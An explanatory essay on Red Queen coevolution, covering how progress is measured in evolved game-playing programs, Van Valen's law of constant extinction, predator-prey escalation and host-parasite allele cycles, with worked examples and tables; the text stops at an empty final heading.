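# Red Queen dynamics: do coevolutionary arms races make absolute progress?

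## What the Red Queen is, and three meanings of progress

The Red Queen effect appears when two sides adapt to each other. Both keep changing, but each side's success against its current opponents stays level, or changes in ways that don't show much about whether either side has improved. Biologists were the first to encounter the problem, in species that hunt, infect or compete with one another. Computer scientists later encountered it when they evolved programs by making them compete, and it also arises in AI systems that learn by playing against an opponent.

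Suppose two populations of game-playing programs, A and B, play against each other. In each generation, the programs that win the most games leave the most copies, with small random changes, and these copies make up the next generation. After a thousand generations, the programs in both populations are very different from the original ones, but A still wins half of its games against B, as it did at the start. Whether either population has become better at the game depends on which opponents we use to measure improvement.

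The name comes from Lewis Carroll's *Through the Looking-Glass*, where the Red Queen tells Alice that "it takes all the running you can do to keep in the same place" (Vance and Shackelford, 2021, *The Red Queen Effect*).

### Several things with one name

Leigh Van Valen, an American evolutionary biologist, borrowed the image of the Red Queen in 1973 to explain a pattern in the fossil record. Within a given group of organisms, old lineages seemed no safer from extinction than young ones. He proposed that other species make up much of a species' environment, so an improvement in one makes life harder for its neighbours, and all of them must keep adapting just to survive.

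The phrase has since spread so widely that Strotz, Simões and colleagues (2018), in *Getting somewhere with the Red Queen*, call the hypothesis "both familiar and murky". Many biologists now associate it with parasites and sex. In that version, parasites adapt to whichever host type is common and rare types escape them, so sexual parents, whose offspring vary, can compete with asexual rivals that multiply faster. This use narrowed the idea, according to a Royal Society (2014) interview about a review of the subject. Brockhurst, Chapman and colleagues (2014), in *Running with the Red Queen*, return to the wider meaning, in which species must keep evolving to survive their evolving enemies, while their average fitness relative to those enemies stays the same. They include several patterns, among them gene variants that rise and fall in turn and traits that escalate, such as the thickness of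 a camellia's fruit wall and the length of the snout a weevil uses to drill through it. Calling a case Red Queen dynamics therefore leaves open whether abilities build up or cycle.

Some researchers who evolve programs have stretched the term further, using "Red Queen dynamics" for populations that adapt endlessly to their current competitors and never improve in general. Miconi (2007) objects in *The Road to Everywhere*, a doctoral thesis on artificial evolution, that Van Valen's hypothesis never ruled out long-term progress. For Van Valen, keeping in the same place meant staying alive.

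All of these uses share a measurement problem. If foxes catch as many rabbits as ever, a biologist cannot tell from this whether either species has become faster.

### Why a level win rate settles so little

Coevolution is change in two or more populations or systems, each of which alters what counts as success for the others. A change in species A shifts which traits are advantageous in species B. B changes in response, and this shifts which traits are favored in A.

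In biology, fitness is success in leaving descendants. In an evolutionary algorithm, a program that repeatedly copies and varies its best candidate solutions, fitness is a score. If an algorithm evolves bridge designs and puts every design through the same load test, a rising score means better bridges. But when the score comes from contests with opponents who are also changing, a change in score can reflect a change in the opponents. Cartlidge and Bullock (2004), in *Unpicking Tartan CIAO Plots*, a study of programs that play rock-paper-scissors, therefore call plots of such relative fitness over time "effectively meaningless". The plot alone doesn't show whether the system is progressing, cycling or drifting at random.

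In this invented example, we take four champions from each side of the thousand-generation contest, at equal intervals, and label them A0 to A3 and B0 to B3. A champion is the best individual of its generation, judged against that generation's opponents. The payoff matrix below, a table of how strategies score against each other, shows the percentage of games that the A player in each row wins against the B player in each column. Both sides grow steadily stronger, and each extra interval of evolution adds 15 percentage points to a player's win rate against the same opponent.

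| | B0 | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A0 | 50 | 35 | 20 | 5 |
| A1 | 65 | 50 | 35 | 20 |
| A2 | 80 | 65 | 50 | 35 |
| A3 | 95 | 80 | 65 | 50 |

During the contest, only players of the same generation meet, so the observer sees only the diagonal from top left to bottom right, where all four entries are 50.

In rock-paper-scissors, with a draw counting as half a win, suppose both sides begin by always throwing rock. Paper beats rock, so both switch to paper at the same time. Both then switch to scissors, and from scissors back to rock. Each new move beats the one the opponent was playing before the switch, and the diagonal is again 50 throughout.

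There is also a duller history, in which the programs change by chance in ways that make no difference to how well they play. Every cell of that matrix is 50, the diagonal included. The three histories come apart only when a player meets opponents from other generations:

| History | Each A champion against its contemporary | A3 against B0 | A3 against B1 | A3 against B2 | A3 against B3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
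| Steady improvement | 50 every time | 95 | 80 | 65 | 50 |
| Cycling | 50 every time | 50 | 0 | 100 | 50 |
| Drift | 50 every time | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |

Real populations do not move so neatly in step, but similar cycling appeared when Cartlidge and Bullock bred two populations of 20 rock-paper-scissors players for 256 generations. Each player had its own probabilities for the three moves. In the simplest version, the system returned to its starting point about every 40 generations, while selection in both populations kept favouring the players that did best against their current opponents.

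A rising win rate is no easier to interpret. Under the rule behind the first matrix, A's rate rises from 50 to 65 percent whether A improves by one step while B stays the same or B gets one step worse while A stays the same. The rate correctly shows who would win today, which may be all that matters to a rabbit, but a series of these rates over time doesn't show whether A has improved.

### Local, historical and global progress

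In a 1979 thought experiment, the zoologists Richard Dawkins and John Krebs had already judged predators' progress against prey from another era. Their paper *Arms races between and within species* describes an arms race as a runaway escalation in which an adaptation in one lineage provokes a counter-adaptation in another, and so on. They saw no reason why predators should become more successful against the prey of their own day. But in a passage that Miconi quotes, they suppose that modern predators might massacre the prey of the Eocene, some 40 million years ago, and that an Eocene predator chasing modern prey might be like a Spitfire chasing a jet.

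Miconi generalizes from this change of opponents, arguing that calling one player better than another requires a set of opponents on which to compare them and a criterion for combining the results. If a player defeats everybody except one opponent, Z, while Z loses to everybody else, hardly anyone would call Z the better player, even though Z wins their direct match. The criterion might be the average score or, more strictly, Pareto dominance, which requires a player to do at least as well as its rival against every opponent in the set, and better against at least one.

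With the criterion fixed, Miconi distinguishes kinds of progress by the set of opponents:

- Local progress: new individuals do better than their ancestors against the opponents of the moment.
- Historical progress: new individuals do better than their ancestors against all the opponents met so far in the same race.
- Global progress: new individuals do better than their ancestors against all possible opponents.

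In each case, we compare how a new individual and its own ancestor do against the same opponents. If A3 does better against B0 than A0 did, that is evidence of progress. A3 beating B0 is not enough, because A0 may have done just as well.

The invented matrices show that a race can make local progress at every step without making historical progress. In the steadily improving race, A3 averages 72.5 against the four B champions and A0 averages 27.5. A3 also does better against each champion separately, so the race makes historical progress whether judged by average score or by Pareto dominance. In the cycling race, every step was local progress, but A3 and A0 both average 50 because both always throw rock. The paper player A1 averages 62.5, but only because rock appears twice among the four opponents. Pareto dominance cannot rank A1 and A3, since A1 does better against rock and A3 does better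 against scissors.

Selection directly produces only local progress, because it depends on who leaves more offspring under present conditions. A rabbit's ability to escape a kind of fox that died out long ago does not add to its litter, and neither does a defence against foxes that have yet to evolve. If the old ability takes resources to maintain, selection will favour rabbits that lack it. Miconi concludes that anyone who expects longer-run progress has to name an additional cause for it. In a computer, an archive of earlier opponents can easily supply that cause. It brings past opponents back into the present contest, so historical progress becomes a form of local progress.

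Historical progress may still fall short of global progress. Suppose that every B player in the steadily improving race attacked from the left. A's champions would become very good at guarding the left, but a newcomer that attacked from the right might beat A3 as easily as it would have beaten A0. Stefano Nolfi and Dario Floreano found something similar in a predator-prey study, which Miconi and Channon describe in *Analysing co-evolution among artificial 3D creatures*. Robots that evolved against an archive of past champions beat their own ancestors' opponents more reliably than robots that evolved without one did, but they sometimes lost when the two kinds met.

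Miconi (2009), in *Why Coevolution Doesn't "Work"*, compares confusing historical progress with global progress to the common machine learning mistake of testing a system on its training examples. A system may do well on such a test only because it has seen the examples before. Past opponents in the same race are the training examples, so plots that match each champion against earlier opponents have the same weakness.

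Global progress is what most people have in mind when they ask whether an arms race has led anywhere, but it usually cannot be observed directly. Cartlidge and Bullock describe each player by three whole numbers that add up to 100, the percentages for rock, paper and scissors. That allows 5,151 players, few enough for a computer to test a new player against all of them. A robot whose behaviour depends on continuously adjustable connection weights has too many possible opponents to list, so any finite test samples them and gives only an estimate.

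The quality of the estimate depends on which opponents are sampled. Randomly drawn opponents are an unbiased sample, but most are weak. *Global progress in competitive co-evolution* (2025), which compares methods for evolving predator and prey robots, tests robots against champions from independent evolutionary runs, which they have never met. In its "cross-test", the best robots from several runs under one condition face the best opponents from several other runs. This is much harder than facing past opponents from the same run. It is still not a neutral test, because runs that use the same simulator, robot body and learning method may well produce robots with the same weaknesses.

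Even with a complete list of opponents, we would still have to choose a criterion for ranking players. Averaged over all 5,151 players, every rock-paper-scissors strategy scores exactly 50, because each opponent that leans towards paper has a counterpart that leans equally towards scissors or rock. Miconi maintains that a global scale exists even where nobody can compute it. In this game, average score provides such a scale, but it ranks all players equally. The player that throws each move a third of the time stands out only when players are judged by their worst result against any opponent.

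### Four ways for a race to end

Dawkins and Krebs did not assume that arms races go on for ever, and they named four long-run outcomes:

- One lineage drives the other to extinction.
- One side reaches its optimum and thereby keeps the other from reaching its own. Their "life-dinner principle" suggests how the sides can become so unequal: a fox that loses a chase loses a dinner, while a rabbit that loses one loses its life, so selection presses harder on rabbits.
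- Both sides settle at a mutual local optimum, where no small change would help either. Their example is the coevolution of flowers and bees.
- The race has no stable end and cycles continuously.

Before an extinction, the win rate moves towards 0 or 100 per cent. In the other outcomes, it can stay flat. A side at its optimum may keep winning 90 per cent of contests against an opponent that cannot counter it. At a mutual local optimum, the rate stays where it was when both sides stopped changing. When both sides cycle in step, as in the rock-paper-scissors case, it stays at 50 per cent indefinitely. A flat win rate can therefore occur whether the two sides are constantly changing or have stopped.

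Simione and Nolfi (2019) treat a prolonged arms race with global progress as a further possibility beyond the four listed, and caution that long-lasting progress against competitors need not be global. Cartlidge and Bullock add disengagement, which may be temporary. It occurs when one side gets so far ahead that all its opponents lose equally, and selection can no longer favor the better ones among them. According to *Global progress in competitive co-evolution*, early attempts to evolve competing robots usually ended in the endless cycle. The robots made real progress at first, but then they kept improving against their current opponents while getting worse against strategies that those opponents would later use again.

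## Constant extinction and escalation in the fossil record

According to *Reconciling taxon senescence with the Red Queen's Hypothesis* (Žliobaitė, Fortelius and Stenseth, 2017), Leigh Van Valen wanted to show that taxa (named groups of organisms, such as species, genera or families) become more likely to die out as they get older. He found that they do not, and this result led him to the Red Queen hypothesis.

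### Reading a survivorship curve

For his 1973 paper, Van Valen collected the geological lifespans of some 25,000 taxa, according to *Abiotic vs. biotic causes of macroevolution* in the online textbook Digital Atlas of Ancient Life. Within each larger group, he counted how many members lasted at least 10 million years, at least 20 million, and so on. A survivorship curve plots these counts against taxon age, regardless of when the taxa lived, so a family that lived from 450 to 400 million years ago counts the same as one that lived from 200 to 150 million years ago.

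The vertical axis is logarithmic, so equal distances represent equal ratios, and a fall from 100 to 50 takes up as much space as a fall from 50 to 25. A straight downward line on such a plot means that the same fraction of the remaining taxa disappears in every interval. Solé, in *Revisiting Van Valen’s Red Queen Hypothesis* (2021), writes this as exponential decay:

N(t) = N₀e^(−δt)

N₀ is the number of taxa at the start, N(t) is the number left after time t, and δ is the extinction rate. Half of the taxa are gone after time ln 2 / δ.

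Van Valen's data on extinct families of brachiopods, sea animals with two-part shells, include 180 families that lasted at least 10 million years and only four that lasted more than 250 million. If the extinction risk δ was constant over the 240 million years in between, it was ln(180/4) / 240, or about 0.016 per million years. Half the families alive at any age would then be extinct about 44 million years later. The table below covers the intermediate ages, and its last column shows an invented alternative in which families become safer as they age.

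| Age in millions of years | Families left at constant risk | Logarithm (base 10) of that number | Families left if risk fell with age |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 180 | 2.26 | 180 |
| 50 | 95 | 1.98 | 95 |
| 90 | 51 | 1.70 | 57 |
| 130 | 27 | 1.43 | 38 |
| 170 | 14 | 1.15 | 28 |
| 210 | 8 | 0.88 | 23 |
| 250 | 4 | 0.60 | 20 |

In the second column, 47 per cent of the remaining families disappear in each 40-million-year step, so the logarithm of the number left falls by the same amount each time. In the last column, the loss starts at 47 per cent and shrinks by seven percentage points with each step. On a logarithmic plot that curve would flatten, and 20 families instead of four would reach 250 million years.

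Only the 180 and the 4 come from Van Valen. A straight line fits any two points, so this calculation illustrates constant risk but cannot test it. His evidence was that the other points, for brachiopod families and many other groups, also lay close to straight lines. He concluded that a taxon's probability of extinction does not depend on its age, which he called the law of constant extinction. In *Taxonomic Survivorship Curves* (1979), he restricted the law to "ecologically homogeneous" taxa and said it held, within observed error, for all, or almost all, of those with available data.

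If the law holds, lineages do not become better at surviving, however long they adapt. A brachiopod family that has undergone natural selection for 200 million years is as likely to go extinct as one that appeared recently.

### One species' gain as the others' loss

Extinction rates differed between groups. Early trilobites died out about twice as fast as late ones, and Mesozoic ammonites faster still, according to *The Original Red Queen's Hypothesis* (Occam's Typewriter, 2010). *Van Valen's 'law'*, a reference entry, notes that bivalve genera last on average ten times as long as mammal genera. Van Valen therefore had to explain why extinction risk depended on a group's way of life but not on age.

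Van Valen's explanation begins with species that share an adaptive zone, which is roughly a way of making a living. He treated their competition for the same limited resources as a zero-sum game, in which one species' gains equal the others' total losses. For the losing species, the environment has deteriorated even if the climate has stayed the same. If they adapt well enough to recover their share, they make conditions worse for the species that had gained.

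Suppose three species of grazers share 100 units of plant food a year and take 40, 35 and 25 units. The first evolves to feed faster and takes 46, which leaves 54 for the other two. They then evolve to feed faster as well, and the shares return to 40, 35 and 25. All three now feed faster than their ancestors did, but each eats as much as before.

The essay *Do species age?* compares this picture with Charles Darwin's image of nature as ten thousand sharp wedges, where hammering one deeper pushes others out. In the later paper *Evolution as a Zero Sum Game for Energy* (1980), Van Valen measured fitness by "expansive energy", the energy that organisms use for growth and reproduction, because he saw serious disadvantages in counting offspring.

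The zero-sum premise does not by itself produce a straight survivorship curve. If weaker species keep dying out, the survivors should be stronger on average, and old lineages should be safer than young ones. Van Valen's reply, as Occam's Typewriter explains it, was that species face different kinds of threat, and surviving one gives little protection against the next. Species vulnerable to one kind of disease can accumulate while that disease is absent. An outbreak then removes many of them, so a second outbreak soon afterwards kills few. Meanwhile, new predators and competitors cause other extinctions, and the total loss stays near a constant average.

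However, straight lines cannot confirm this mechanism, because any cause that affects old and young taxa equally would produce them, including a steady rate of volcanic eruptions.

### What pooling does to the curves

Van Valen's curves pool taxa from different dates, so they can hide a crisis at one date. A mass extinction kills taxa of many ages at once, which spreads its victims along the whole curve. The Digital Atlas objects that extinction rates have varied enormously over the history of life. This variation counts against Van Valen's broader claim that a group's environment deteriorates at a constant rate, but it does not show that old and young taxa face different risks at any one date.

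The restriction to ecologically homogeneous groups also matters because pooling taxa with different extinction risks can make risk seem to fall with age even when no species has become safer. Suppose a group contains 100 fragile species, half of which die out in each interval, and 100 durable ones, a tenth of which do. In the first interval the group loses 60 of its 200 species, or 30 per cent. In the next it loses 34 of the remaining 140, or about 24 per cent, because half of the fragile species have already gone.

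The rank of the taxa also matters, because a genus dies out only when its last species does. If each species independently has a 20 per cent chance of dying out in an interval, so does a genus with one species, but a genus with three has a 0.8 per cent chance. Simpson (2006), in *A Hierarchical View of the Shape of Survivorship Curves*, traces the shape of a genus survivorship curve to how quickly species appear and disappear within genera. A straight line for families is therefore poor evidence that species face constant extinction risk.

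### Does extinction risk depend on age?

Later tests have often found that extinction risk does depend on a group's age. In *The Red Queen Revisited* (2008), Finnegan, Payne and Wang report that older genera of marine animals had a lower risk of extinction in most intervals of the Phanerozoic, roughly the past 540 million years. Older genera also tend to contain more species and cover wider areas, and defenders of the law of constant extinction had used this to argue that the risk for each species might still be constant.

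*Multiple drivers and lineage-specific insect extinctions during the Permo–Triassic* (2022) compares insect extinctions in calm periods with those in a mass extinction. Its statistical model estimates a shape parameter, which equals 1 if a lineage's age makes no difference to its extinction risk and exceeds 1 if risk rises with age. The estimate was 2.3 for the calm period from 264 to 255 million years ago and 1.8 for the one from 234 to 212 million years ago, but both credible intervals (the ranges that probably contain the true value) included 1. During the mass extinction at the end of the Permian, the estimate rose to 9.2, with an interval from 2.4 to 18.7, so older lineages were clearly at greater risk. The finding for calm periods supports Van Valen only weakly, because the earlier interval runs from 0.6 to 4.7 and is also consistent with a considerable effect of age.

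Researchers at the University of Zurich found from 20,000 fossils covering the past 145 million years that younger species of sharks and rays were more vulnerable to extinction, as Nautilus reported in *What Does Evolutionary Age Have to Do with a Species Extinction* (2025). An earlier review, *Origins of Biodiversity* (2016), found evidence that extinction risk can rise or fall with species age. Constant extinction looks doubtful as a universal law, although it may still describe some groups in some periods.

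If older species are safer from extinction, it doesn't necessarily mean that lineages get better at surviving. Neutral theory, a model from ecology, produces the same pattern while treating all species as equally good competitors whose numbers rise and fall through random births and deaths. A new species starts with a small population that a run of bad luck can wipe out. If it happens to spread, it becomes safer, though its equals can still replace it. Saulsbury and colleagues applied this model to the fossils of graptoloids, a group of extinct plankton. The University of Kansas, in *Scientists may have cracked the ‘aging process’ in species*, describes the fit as surprisingly accurate, though Saulsbury still sees value in the Red Queen.

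Johnson (2025), in *Curve-fitting alone cannot validate neutral theory*, disputes how much such a fit can establish. He built a rival model in which species never compete with each other. Each population X grows at a rate r, suffers random environmental shocks of size σ and cannot exceed a ceiling K:

dX = rX dt + σX dW

The term dW stands for the random shocks. The shape of the survivorship curve depends on K and σ, and some values give young species a high risk of extinction. Johnson also argues that the Red Queen hypothesis is compatible with greater risk for young species, even though Van Valen insisted on constant risk. Young species often have small ranges, for example, and a species that gradually changes into another may look extinct in the fossil record. The same curve can therefore fit a world where species compete constantly, one where they are equals, or one where they don't compete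 at all.

Extinction rates can also be compared across geological time instead of across the ages of groups. *Decline in extinction rates* describes a long fall in the average rate for marine families and genera since the Cambrian period, interrupted by large extinctions. Lineages may have become hardier, but the rate could also have fallen because short-lived groups disappeared and long-lived ones remained, as in the example of fragile and durable species, or because later families contained more species.

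### Climate, geology and the peak of a taxon

Many palaeontologists now attribute extinction mainly to the physical environment. Anthony Barnosky named this view the Court Jester in 2001 because the environment, like a jester, changes capriciously. Elisabeth Vrba had already proposed a detailed version, the turnover-pulse hypothesis, in which climate change forces many species to retreat to isolated patches of suitable habitat, where some populations die out and others diverge into new species. Extinctions and new species should therefore cluster around climate shifts, even across groups that have little to do with each other.

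The Digital Atlas supports the Court Jester hypothesis and questions whether species often drive each other to extinction. Lions and hyenas have lived and fought in the same parts of Africa for about three million years, and neither has changed much in form or displaced the other. This is good evidence against continual change in the skeleton, but changes in behaviour or immunity would leave little trace in bones. Solé, however, points to work on land mammals of the past 66 million years that strongly supports the Red Queen. He suggests that competition may dominate over short periods and climate over long ones.

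Competition and climate may also matter at different points in a taxon's history. University of Wisconsin–Madison researchers found that environmental change contributed to extinctions in foraminifera, single-celled organisms whose shells accumulate on the sea floor, while biological factors promoted the formation of new species.

Žliobaitė and colleagues used a similar division to reconcile ageing with the Red Queen. Fossil taxa commonly spread, reach one peak and then dwindle, so a plot of the number of sites they occupy over time looks like a hat. This seems to contradict the law that a taxon's age does not affect its risk of extinction. In their simulations, however, random ups and downs produced the hat shape when a taxon that had just expanded was more likely to expand again. They argue that this momentum is realistic because organisms cannot change their inherited traits all at once.

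They then asked whether the peaks and extinctions of large mammal genera coincided with strong competition or with environmental change. They measured competition by the average number of genera per site, and the environment by the average height of the animals' tooth crowns, which reflects the productivity of the vegetation. The table shows correlations, where 1 means two quantities rise and fall in perfect proportion and 0 means they have no linear relationship.

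| Region | Time units | Competition and peaks | Environment and peaks | Competition and extinctions | Environment and extinctions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| North America | 18 | 0.48 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.55 |
| Europe | 13 | 0.86 | 0.14 | 0.47 | 0.63 |
| Turkana Basin, Africa | 6 | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.65 |

In North America and Europe, the peaks of taxa are associated with competition, and their extinctions are associated more with the environment. Žliobaitė and colleagues propose that competition determines when a taxon stops expanding, while its extinction, which comes when it is already rare, depends more on the environment. They suggest renaming Van Valen's law the "Law of Constant Peaking".

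The Turkana figures do not fit this division, because peaks there correlate as strongly with the environment as with competition. The record has only six time units, so chance could produce large correlations. In simulated random records of that length, the correlation between competition and peaks averaged 0.32, with a standard deviation of 0.39.

### Predators and armoured prey

The fossils of sea snails and their predators show lasting change. In 1977, the palaeontologist Geerat Vermeij described a "Mesozoic marine revolution", mainly in the Jurassic and Cretaceous periods, about 200 to 66 million years ago. Crabs and lobsters with crushing claws, fishes with crushing teeth and snails that drill through shells became more important predators in shallow seas. Snails with loosely coiled, easily broken shells became rarer there, while snails with thick walls, narrow openings and spines became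 more common. Many other animals burrowed into the sediment, and stalked sea lilies largely retreated to deeper water.

Vermeij calls this pattern escalation. In his account, enemies are the main source of selection, and both the dangers they pose and the defences against them grow over time. Unlike an arms race in the sense of Dawkins and Krebs, escalation does not require each side to respond to the other. Crabs may evolve stronger claws because they fight other crabs, and the snails they eat must then cope with those claws.

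Snails also leave a record of failed attacks, because a snail that survives a bite repairs its shell and keeps a scar. Vermeij and his colleagues found repairs more common in fossil snails from about the Cretaceous onwards than in earlier ones. This increase alone cannot show that shells became stronger, because either more frequent attacks or tougher shells alone would raise the number of scars per survivor.

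Shell shape and thickness allow a more direct comparison. An engineer can use a press to measure the force needed to break shells of different ages and designs, without a predator from any period. By that measure, a thicker shell is better in an absolute sense. However, the press tests only resistance to crushing, and a snail that resists crushing may still starve or be killed by a predator that drills through its shell.

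### Unequal stakes

Dawkins and Krebs's life-dinner principle suggests why one side might improve faster than the other. A rabbit that loses a chase dies, while a fox that loses one only misses a meal. A mutation that makes foxes slightly slower may therefore persist for generations, while selection removes the same defect from rabbits more quickly. Other things being equal, the rabbit lineage should stay ahead.

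Predators often risk more than a missed meal. If rabbits became so fast that most foxes went hungry, selection for speed in foxes would strengthen. Some prey can also kill their attackers. Some populations of garter snakes that eat poisonous newts have evolved strong resistance to the poison.

Dawkins and Krebs also pointed out that every cuckoo descends from cuckoos that fooled a host, while many of the host's ancestors never encountered a cuckoo. Selection on cuckoos to deceive may therefore be stronger than selection on hosts to detect them, even though a host that raises a cuckoo can lose its whole brood.

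These inequalities affect how quickly traits change, but we cannot infer from them how long a lineage will last. Predators can kill individual rabbits and select intensely for speed even when the species is in no danger of extinction.

### Better armour, the same odds

Escalation and constant extinction can both be true, because Vermeij compares what organisms can do and Van Valen measured how long their lineages last. Suppose the force needed to crush a typical snail rises from 100 to 400 newtons over 50 million years, and the force of crabs' claws rises in proportion. The shells are four times as strong, but crabs still kill half of the snails they attack, so predation threatens the snail species as much as before. Even if the snails gained an advantage over crabs, their lineage might be just as likely to die out when the sea cools.

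Van Valen's argument is compatible with escalation, since species may improve over time while continuing to face new threats. His law of constant extinction rules out only improvement that makes a taxon less likely to go extinct as it ages. A straight survivorship curve therefore does not show that the organisms have not improved.

Vermeij accepts escalation but rejects much of the Red Queen. Vermeij and Roopnarine (2013), in *Reining in the Red Queen*, deny that adaptation is continuous, that organisms are important agents of extinction, and that species divide a fixed quantity of resources. They argue that most organisms function adequately in less-than-ideal conditions, so a change in their surroundings need not lead to adaptation. In their three-species evolutionary game, all three species kept adapting in only a very small minority of possible outcomes.

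Their objection to the zero-sum premise is the most relevant to the question of progress. They argue that cooperation and facilitation, in which one species improves conditions for another, can make an ecosystem more productive and so increase its supply of resources. In the grazer example, if the animals' dung fertilized the soil and raised the yearly supply of plants from 100 to 150 units, the three species could take 60, 52.5 and 37.5 units. Each would have 50% more food, but its share of the total would be the same.

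## How hosts and parasites chase each other in cycles

In many contests between hosts and parasites, the parasite succeeds by fitting its host rather than by being stronger. These contests therefore leave no measure of strength to compare, the way engineers can compare the shell strength of fossil snails. Both sides can evolve quickly while repeatedly returning to types they had before.

### Infection as a match

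The simplest description of such a contest is the matching-alleles model. An allele is one of the alternative versions of a gene. In the basic form that MacPherson and Otto (2018) set out, one gene with two alleles on each side decides the outcome. This gives two types of host and two types of parasite, and each type of parasite does best on the corresponding type of host. *Coevolutionary theory of hosts and parasites* (Buckingham and Ashby, 2022), a review of 219 theoretical papers, mentions bacterial infections of crustaceans as a real case in which the parasite must match its host.

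Suppose type 1 parasites can infect only type 1 hosts, and type 2 parasites only type 2 hosts. Let h be the share of hosts that are type 1, and p the share of parasites that are type 1. In each generation, every individual meets one random member of the other species. An infected host loses a fraction a of its offspring, and a parasite that fails to infect loses a fraction b of its offspring.

A type 1 host meets a type 1 parasite with probability p, so its expected fitness is 1 − ap. For a type 2 host it is 1 − a(1 − p). A type 1 parasite fails with probability 1 − h, which gives it a fitness of 1 − b(1 − h), and a type 2 parasite has a fitness of 1 − bh. To find a type's share in the next generation, we multiply its present share by its fitness and divide by the average fitness of its population:

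h′ = h(1 − ap) / [h(1 − ap) + (1 − h)(1 − a(1 − p))]

p′ = p(1 − b(1 − h)) / [p(1 − b(1 − h)) + (1 − p)(1 − bh)]

Type 1 hosts become more common whenever type 1 parasites are in the minority, and type 1 parasites become more common whenever type 1 hosts are in the majority.

These two rules produce a rare-type advantage. When a host type is common, the parasites that infect it multiply, and hosts of the other type escape them. The advantage is delayed, though, because a rare host type does not benefit until the parasites have shifted towards the other type.

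### Twenty generations

Suppose that 60 per cent of hosts and 50 per cent of parasites are type 1. Meeting a matching parasite lowers a host's fitness from 1 to 0.5, and meeting a host that doesn't match lowers a parasite's fitness by the same amount. The parasites are evenly split, so both types of host have a fitness of 0.75 and the mix of hosts doesn't change. A type 1 parasite meets a matching host 60 per cent of the time, so its fitness is 1 − 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.8, against 0.7 for type 2. The share of type 1 parasites therefore rises to (0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.7), or 53.3 per cent.

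Now type 1 hosts are at a disadvantage. Their fitness is 1 − 0.5 × 0.533 = 0.733, and that of type 2 hosts is 0.767. The share of type 1 hosts falls to (0.6 × 0.733) / (0.6 × 0.733 + 0.4 × 0.767), or 58.9 per cent. Repeating these steps gives the following percentages:

| Generation | Hosts of type 1 | Parasites of type 1 | Contacts that lead to infection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 |
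| 1 | 60.0 | 53.3 | 50.7 |
| 2 | 58.9 | 56.6 | 51.2 |
| 3 | 56.8 | 59.5 | 51.3 |
| 4 | 53.6 | 61.7 | 50.8 |
| 5 | 49.7 | 62.8 | 49.9 |
| 10 | 33.7 | 49.5 | 50.2 |
| 15 | 50.5 | 29.5 | 49.8 |
| 20 | 75.2 | 49.7 | 49.9 |

By generation 5, type 1 hosts have lost their majority, but 63 per cent of parasites are still type 1 because that type had the advantage in earlier generations. These parasites keep reducing the share of type 1 hosts until generation 10. By then type 1 parasites have lost their majority too, and type 1 hosts start to recover.

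Without the delay, the oscillation would disappear. If the parasites could adjust instantly, so that p always equalled h, the more common host type would decline in every generation until each type made up 50 per cent of the hosts.

The swings in the table also grow. The majority host type peaks at 60 per cent, then at 66 per cent (type 2, in generation 10) and then at 75 per cent. This happens because both populations change in whole-generation steps, each responding to the other's state before the step. Similarly, someone who tries to circle a pole by taking straight steps at right angles to it ends each step slightly farther out. Near the 50–50 point, the distance from it grows by about 5 per cent each generation.

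With continuous reproduction the overshoot vanishes. Song, Gokhale and colleagues (2015), in *Host-parasite coevolution in populations of constant and variable size*, model this case. When both sides face the same cost a and the populations keep a constant size, their equations for matching alleles reduce to:

dh/dt = a h(1 − h)(1 − 2p)

dp/dt = a p(1 − p)(2h − 1)

In these equations h(1 − h)p(1 − p) stays constant, so the two populations go round a closed loop. From the same starting point, the type 1 share in each population would always stay between 40 and 60 per cent.

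Even in continuous time, whether the cycles last depends on how individuals compete. In *How long do Red Queen dynamics survive under genetic drift*, Schenk, Schulenburg and Traulsen (2020) found that cycles were steady when individuals competed in pairs, but shrank until they disappeared when each individual competed with its whole population. Buckingham and Ashby therefore warn that a model may oscillate only because it uses discrete time, though discrete steps are a reasonable approximation for some annual plants and insects.

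### No type is better

In the table, the infection rate stays between 45 and 53 per cent across all twenty generations, while the share of type 1 hosts ranges from 34 to 75 per cent. This is the Red Queen effect, and here neither the hosts nor the parasites improve.

We can check this with a fixed test panel that contains equal numbers of both parasite types. The panel infects h × 0.5 + (1 − h) × 0.5 = 50 per cent of any mixture of hosts, so the hosts of generation 20 do exactly as well as those of generation 0.

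An uneven panel could mislead us. The parasites of generation 5 infect hosts of generation 5 in 50 per cent of contacts, hosts of generation 10 in 46 per cent and hosts of generation 20 in 56 per cent, so comparing only the first two groups of hosts would suggest progress. Biologists make such comparisons with living organisms in time-shift experiments.

Song and colleagues point out that with constant population sizes, the model is equivalent to matching pennies, a game in which one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ. Neither heads nor tails is better overall, but at any moment one may be better against a particular opponent. Like the rock-paper-scissors players, hosts and parasites repeatedly make local progress but never global progress.

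A recent experiment suggests that some real contests lack a best type too. In *Host–virus interactions dominate fitness and conceal additive genetic variation*, Belyi, Du and colleagues (2026) tested nine genotypes (genetic types) of fruit fly against ten genotypes of a virus that the flies pass to their offspring. They found no fly that resisted every virus and no virus that did best on every fly. In a commentary on the study, *Dynamism under the hood*, Graham and Chang van Oordt (2026) note that it has not yet shown that rare types have an advantage, and that other processes can also preserve a variety of types.

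### When one type can infect everything

In the gene-for-gene model, by contrast, a type can be better in an absolute sense. The model goes back to Harold Flor's work on flax and the rust fungus that infects it. A host carries either a resistance allele or a susceptible one, and a parasite may carry an allele that defeats the resistance. I call parasites that carry it infective, because the plant literature's word, "virulent", usually means something else in medicine. Infection then occurs in three of the four pairings:

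| | Ordinary parasite | Infective parasite |
|---|---|---|
| Susceptible host | Infection | Infection |
| Resistant host | No infection | Infection |

The infective parasite can live on every host that the ordinary one can, and on resistant hosts as well. It therefore Pareto-dominates the ordinary parasite, just as the resistant host Pareto-dominates the susceptible one. If neither ability has a drawback, resistance spreads because it stops ordinary parasites, and then infective parasites spread because they can infect resistant hosts. In the end every contact leads to infection, as at the start, although both sides have gained an ability.

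With several genes, this can happen repeatedly. A host can stack resistances, and each gives some protection until the parasite has the matching infective allele. Plant breeders drive a version of this race. According to *Genetics of Resistance to the Rust Fungus Coleosporium ipomoeae*, a new resistance allele can protect a crop for years, until a mutation in the pathogen overcomes it and breeders have to introduce another.

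### What costs do to the race

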